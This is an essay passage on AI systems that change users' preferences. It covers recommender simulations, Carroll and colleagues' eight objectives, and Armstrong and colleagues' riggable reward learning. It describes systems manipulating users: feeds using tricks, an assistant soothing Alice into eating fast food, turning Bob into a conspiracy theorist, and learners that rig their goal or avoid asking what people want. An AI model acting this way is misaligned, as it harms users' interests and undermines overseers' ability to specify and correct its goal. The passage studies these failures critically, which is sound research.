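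They also simulated recommenders that picked one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Users were more likely to finish a video if it suited their preferences or if it used tricks that worked on them, such as cliffhangers. Only the match with their preferences made a video worth their time. A recommender with full information about users' preferences and the tricks that worked on them got users to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else (about −2.4 on a scale where doing something else scores 0). One that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to finish about 46 per cent and scored about +3. A third recommender started with data on users' preferences alone, and its choices became worse for them as it learned which tricks worked.

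Gorman and Armstrong chose the scale and assumed that tricks add no enjoyment, so these figures do not describe any real feed. But the simulation shows how a system whose goal is completed videos can become worse for a person as it learns more about them.

Even perfect knowledge of a user's values at every moment would not settle which values a system should serve when they change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up happily eating fast food and approves of what the assistant did, though the Alice who made the request might be horrified.

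### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could maximise when a person's preferences can change. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person's preferences they use to evaluate outcomes.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | That person is living through the moment | It can pay to turn people into higher scorers |
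| Final reward | The person at the end | Hindsight often improves judgement | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Changing the person seems to gain nothing | It can lock in early preferences, or still change the person |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Preferences can develop | It gives up on improving on natural evolution, and can still change the person |
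| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, under policies that leave natural evolution intact | It rules out influence | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | The system cannot plan for later gains | Clickbait can still pay, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | It works if they choose well | The choice is contestable, and the system can still move the person away from that version |
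| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | No version does worse than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

Real-time reward made it worthwhile to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A defender of this objective might reply that Bob's original score was too mild, but making the scores more extreme doesn't solve the problem, because both versions of Bob can do it. If the original Bob had scored the first showing at −1,000 instead of −100, ten steps of influence would have totalled −100 and the system would have left him alone. The converted Bob could then double his own scores, which would bring the total to 800, and the two versions could continue this way indefinitely.

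With final reward, a single showing makes converting Bob worthwhile, because only the converted Bob's score of +100 counts. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge a response after reading it, when flattery may already have won them over.

The natural-shifts and constrained objectives both require an estimate of how a user's preferences would have developed without the system. The natural-shifts objective only changes which preferences are used to score outcomes, while the constrained objective forbids the system from altering how preferences develop. The constrained objective would therefore rule out a tutor that made a child keener on maths than she would otherwise have become.

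An example of privileged reward is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a state, or that a learning method could reliably infer what a person in that state would want.

Under Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability, the system first discards every policy that any version of the person would score below doing nothing. It then discards any remaining policy if another is at least as good for every version and better for at least one. Suppose doing nothing scores 10 with both the health-conscious Alice and the contented Alice. A policy that scores 15 with the first and 9 with the second fails the first step. A policy that scores 11 with both passes the first step, but is discarded in the second if another scores 12 and 11. For Bob, only doing nothing passes, because his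 original self objects to every showing.

Unanimity can also leave a person worse off. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and scores his situation at −1. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units, drinks two, and scores his situation at −5. Every version of Charlie would still rather he drank two units than one, so the policy passes the test. The test is based on how each version ranks the policies and does not account for which version Charlie becomes.

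### The writer's curse

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences does not necessarily protect those preferences, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he was a poet, he would hate it and score each step of that life at −10.

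Suppose, with invented numbers for the rest, that the ambitious Derek scores each step as a poet at +10 and each step without poetry at 0. The assistant spends the first of ten steps persuading him and keeps him writing for the other nine:

by his initial preferences: 0 + (9 × 10) = 90

by his preferences at the time: 0 + (9 × −10) = −90

A system that maximises initial reward would push Derek into poetry and keep him there, because that satisfies his original ambition, even though life as a poet destroys that ambition. Maximising natural-shifts reward leads to the same result, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant.

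Final reward produces a stranger policy, in which the assistant encourages Derek for nine steps and stops on the tenth. He then gives up poetry, regains his ambition and approves in retrospect of the time he spent hating it. This policy scores 90. The assistant leaves him alone only under real-time reward and the two most cautious objectives, but then he doesn't get what he most wants. Better information about a poet's life might not change his mind, because he already accepts that such a life may make him unhappy.

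Optimizing for a user's initial preferences can also lock those preferences in. If a system first measured Bob's preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, its best policy would be to keep him one, and to draw him back if he recovered by chance. Retraining the system on his newer answers might not help, because Bob would still be a conspiracy theorist and would keep asking for the same content.

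A milder kind of lock-in can occur even if the system keeps updating. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values follow changing circumstances at a rate w, while an assistant pulls them back with strength α towards its estimate of their values. The assistant updates that estimate at a rate λ. If circumstances change by v per step, and nothing else affects a person's values, it follows that those values eventually trail behind circumstances by

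lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the lag is 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 triples it to 0.3. If the assistant updates faster, with λ = 0.5, the lag is 0.14.

In this model, people use the assistant more when its estimate is close to their current values, even if both lag behind their circumstances, so a user might not notice. But the pull towards the past is an assumption, much like the built-in drift in the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, and nobody has measured α for a real assistant.

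### Identical numbers, opposite judgements

Carroll and colleagues also describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She does not want the nudge then, but once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, yet the two cases are identical in the formal model. A rule that uses only the model's scores and transitions must therefore treat them alike, so if the common judgement is right, the rule will be wrong about one of them.

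An obvious objection is that the model omits relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model's description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could elicit and encode everything relevant for a system as general as a social media feed. There may still be a right answer for both Bob and Diana, but the argument shows that it has to come partly from judgements that the scores do not contain.

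### A learner that cannot choose its own lesson

The problem is most severe when a system learns its goal while pursuing it, because the system may be able to steer what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out conditions that prevent this. In their example, a child choosing between banking and medicine can ask only one parent and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Banking earns a reward of 10 if banking is the child's goal, and medicine earns 1 if medicine is the goal.

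| What the child expects | What choosing a parent does | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | It determines the goal | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | It leaves the odds the same, but determines the goal if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both will give the same, unknown answer | It only reveals the goal | Uninfluenceable |

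Learning is unriggable if the expected reward function (the average of the possible ones, weighted by their probabilities) is the same whatever the learner does. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the learner can discover but not alter.

A program can still gain by manipulating a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program will play white or black at chess, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win stays at one half, so the learning is unriggable. The program still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

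Riggable learning can also give a program an incentive not to ask what people want. In one simulation, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until the program had asked one of them, its learning rule gave equal probability to doctor and banker as the correct goal. By the program's own scoring, the best policy was to go straight for the banker's money, with an expected reward of 4.9. By the correct goal, this scored −0.1, while going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have scored 0.9. A chatbot could have the same incentive not to ask whether users wanted honest criticism if asking would lower its expected ratings.

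Armstrong and colleagues propose making the goal depend on what would have happened without the learner's interference. For example, a system told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope in an hour's time can easily rig the goal by writing the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise what would have been written had nobody switched it on, writing a new message does not change the goal.

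A comparable goal for a feed would be to satisfy the tastes a user would have had without it. The feed could then no longer change its goal by changing the user, but it could still change the user. Similarly, the assistant can't control Derek's natural ambition, but satisfying that ambition still makes him a miserable poet.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To prevent rigging, designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This conflicts with the wish to correct a system after release, when its mistakes become visible. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

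### When influence is legitimate

A ban on all influence would forbid teaching, so several writers have tried to say which influence is acceptable. Franklin and colleagues distinguish a person's preferences about what to prefer from their preferences about how those preferences form. For example, somebody might want to shed a prejudice but object to a program that removed it with subliminal messages. The group favours influence that engages people's capacity to choose reflectively, serves their interests and helps them towards their own goals. They add that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

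A system can change these preferences too. A chatbot might leave a user fond of flattery and also content to be fond of it. Asking people before long exposure would help, but it again risks locking in their earlier preferences. Another check is whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. The physics instructor's explanation of the evidence for active learning passes this check, while subliminal messages probably fail it. But the check would miss many addictions, since many smokers understand what nicotine does to them.

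People also adjust their preferences to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. He calls such preferences adaptive and argues that satisfying them is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. He contrasts this unconscious adjustment with deliberate efforts to shape one's own character.

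A feed could produce adaptive preferences by leaving something out. A user who never sees documentaries may stop wanting them, and a system that learned from this user's behaviour would then count leaving them out as a success. Showing the user documentaries as often as other options, for long enough, might reveal whether the old taste comes back.

In a 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner argues that many are rational and worth pursuing if the person endorses them. For example, a runner with a bad knee who comes to love swimming has a preference worth pursuing. Elster's argument also weakens the case for using natural preference evolution as a standard, because people without a feed still adapt their preferences to what their town and income allow. The preferences someone would have had without the system may therefore not have been formed freely either.

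Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, challenge the usual justification for recommenders, that they improve people's welfare by satisfying their preferences. They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on outdated economic theories. *Recommended Selves* adds that recommenders influence who people are as well as what they do. If so, a recommender cannot be justified just because its users now like what it recommends.

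A defender could give up the general theory and claim only that a tool that finds songs a listener enjoys is useful, because nobody can search through millions of them. That seems right for a playlist, but it is much less convincing as a defence of a feed that serves a political interest it helped to create.

### Making preference formation the target

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and that designers should govern how it happens. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. A system would try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

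- It should not create lasting conflict between the layers.
- The person should endorse the result in retrospect.
- The system should change preferences only within set limits.
- It should not increase the factual errors that shape preferences.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

These constraints can distinguish cases that look identical in Carroll and colleagues' model. Bob may endorse his conversion afterwards, but the system made him believe falsehoods, whereas it can nudge Diana without giving her any false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint on false beliefs only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, though somebody still has to judge what counts as an error.

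The second constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because the system has changed the person who looks back. The third is meant to compensate by limiting how far preferences may move from a baseline. At each step, the system measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under its own policy and under the baseline policy. The sum of these distances must stay within a set limit.

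A lasting gap of 6 points would therefore use up a budget of 60 in ten months, even if nothing changed after the first month. If the baseline were no program, a reading program that made a child permanently fonder of books would eventually exceed any fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran allow for this by letting the baseline vary, so an educational program might be compared with a human tutor. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. But whoever chooses the baseline then largely decides how much influence the system appears to have.

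Kanwal and Tran criticise Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability for often recommending inaction. The criticism is fair where versions of a person disagree sharply, but Charlie's case shows that the test can permit action, even when it makes him miserable. Kanwal and Tran's own framework avoids this rigidity by leaving the limits, the distance measure and the baseline open, and they say that its five constraints are not uniquely correct. Designers would have to make and defend these decisions themselves, so they could not yet apply the framework as a method.

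### Estimating what the system changed

The equal-menu test could supply the missing factor in the cooking example. If the odds are 1 in the comparison group and 2 among users of the adaptive feed, the feed has roughly doubled them. A system that learns from the feed users' behaviour could correct for this instead of treating the whole preference as the users' own.

The correction works better for groups than for individuals. An average effect of two could mean that the system changed every user moderately or a few enormously, and a single user's record doesn't show how much the system affected her. The comparison group also needs a separately trained model, to avoid the leak that may have affected the sleep-reminder experiment.

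Even a perfect estimate would show only how much the feed had changed people. Using the corrected tastes as the system's goal would amount to using natural-shifts reward, and would have all the same problems. The estimate is more useful as a warning to the people running the system, who can then decide whether they can justify the change.

### Instructions and costly signals

Giving more weight to what users say would help Alice, whose instructions were clear. As a compromise, the system could let her change them at any time but wait a day before applying the change. She could then still change her plan, but not just because she was hungry at dinnertime. The delay gives some weight to both her original and her new preferences, though it assumes that a preference lasting a day deserves more authority than one lasting an hour.

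The wording of a question can also influence the instructions people give. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when it was described by its survival rate than by its death rate. An assistant that words its own questions could obtain the instructions that are easiest to satisfy. Designers could reduce this risk by fixing the wording in advance and testing several versions.

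Users can also try to steer a system through what they click on. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models people who decide deliberately whether to start something but impulsively how long to continue. One example is a person who wants calm music while working, but listens longer to a favourite singer who is distracting. Suppose this person plays the singer for 20 minutes at a time and calm music for 10, and the app maximises listening time. To make calm music the app's better choice, the listener has to accept the singer less than half the time:

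chance of accepting the singer × 20 < 10

A listener who refuses a recommendation gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that steering the algorithm is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead. Those with a shorter horizon end up serving the algorithm's objective. The required horizon can be long, but it can be shortened considerably by a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings no direct benefit. The signal lets users show that they do not want something without refusing it.

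This result comes from a model in which the algorithm responds optimally to users' strategies and people's interests stay fixed during a session. Real buttons work less reliably, as the TikTok audit found. Costly signals also help only people who still object to what they are getting. The listener can press the button to get rid of the singer, but Bob, once converted, would not want to press it.

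### Measures outside the loop

Researchers could also judge the system by something other than the behaviour it learns from. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points to work that measures how good people find a system's recommendations and how confident they feel in their decisions, neither of which clicks reveal. For a feed, researchers could measure users' sleep, or what users choose, after several weeks away from the feed, from a menu that presents all options equally. Tutoring companies can already be judged this way, by their students' results in exams that the companies do not write.

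Such a measure stays outside the feedback loop only while nobody optimises the system for it. Training a recommender on users' reported satisfaction rewards it for influencing those reports. The experiments with outer loops suggest that choosing the best of many versions by the same measure could have a similar effect. A company would therefore do better to reserve some outcomes for occasional audits, preferably by outsiders, and to change the questions from time to time.

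Somebody also has to choose which outcome to measure, and in Derek's case that choice would decide which assistant scored better. Counting his poems would favour the assistant that pushed him to write, while recording his mood would favour the one that left him alone.
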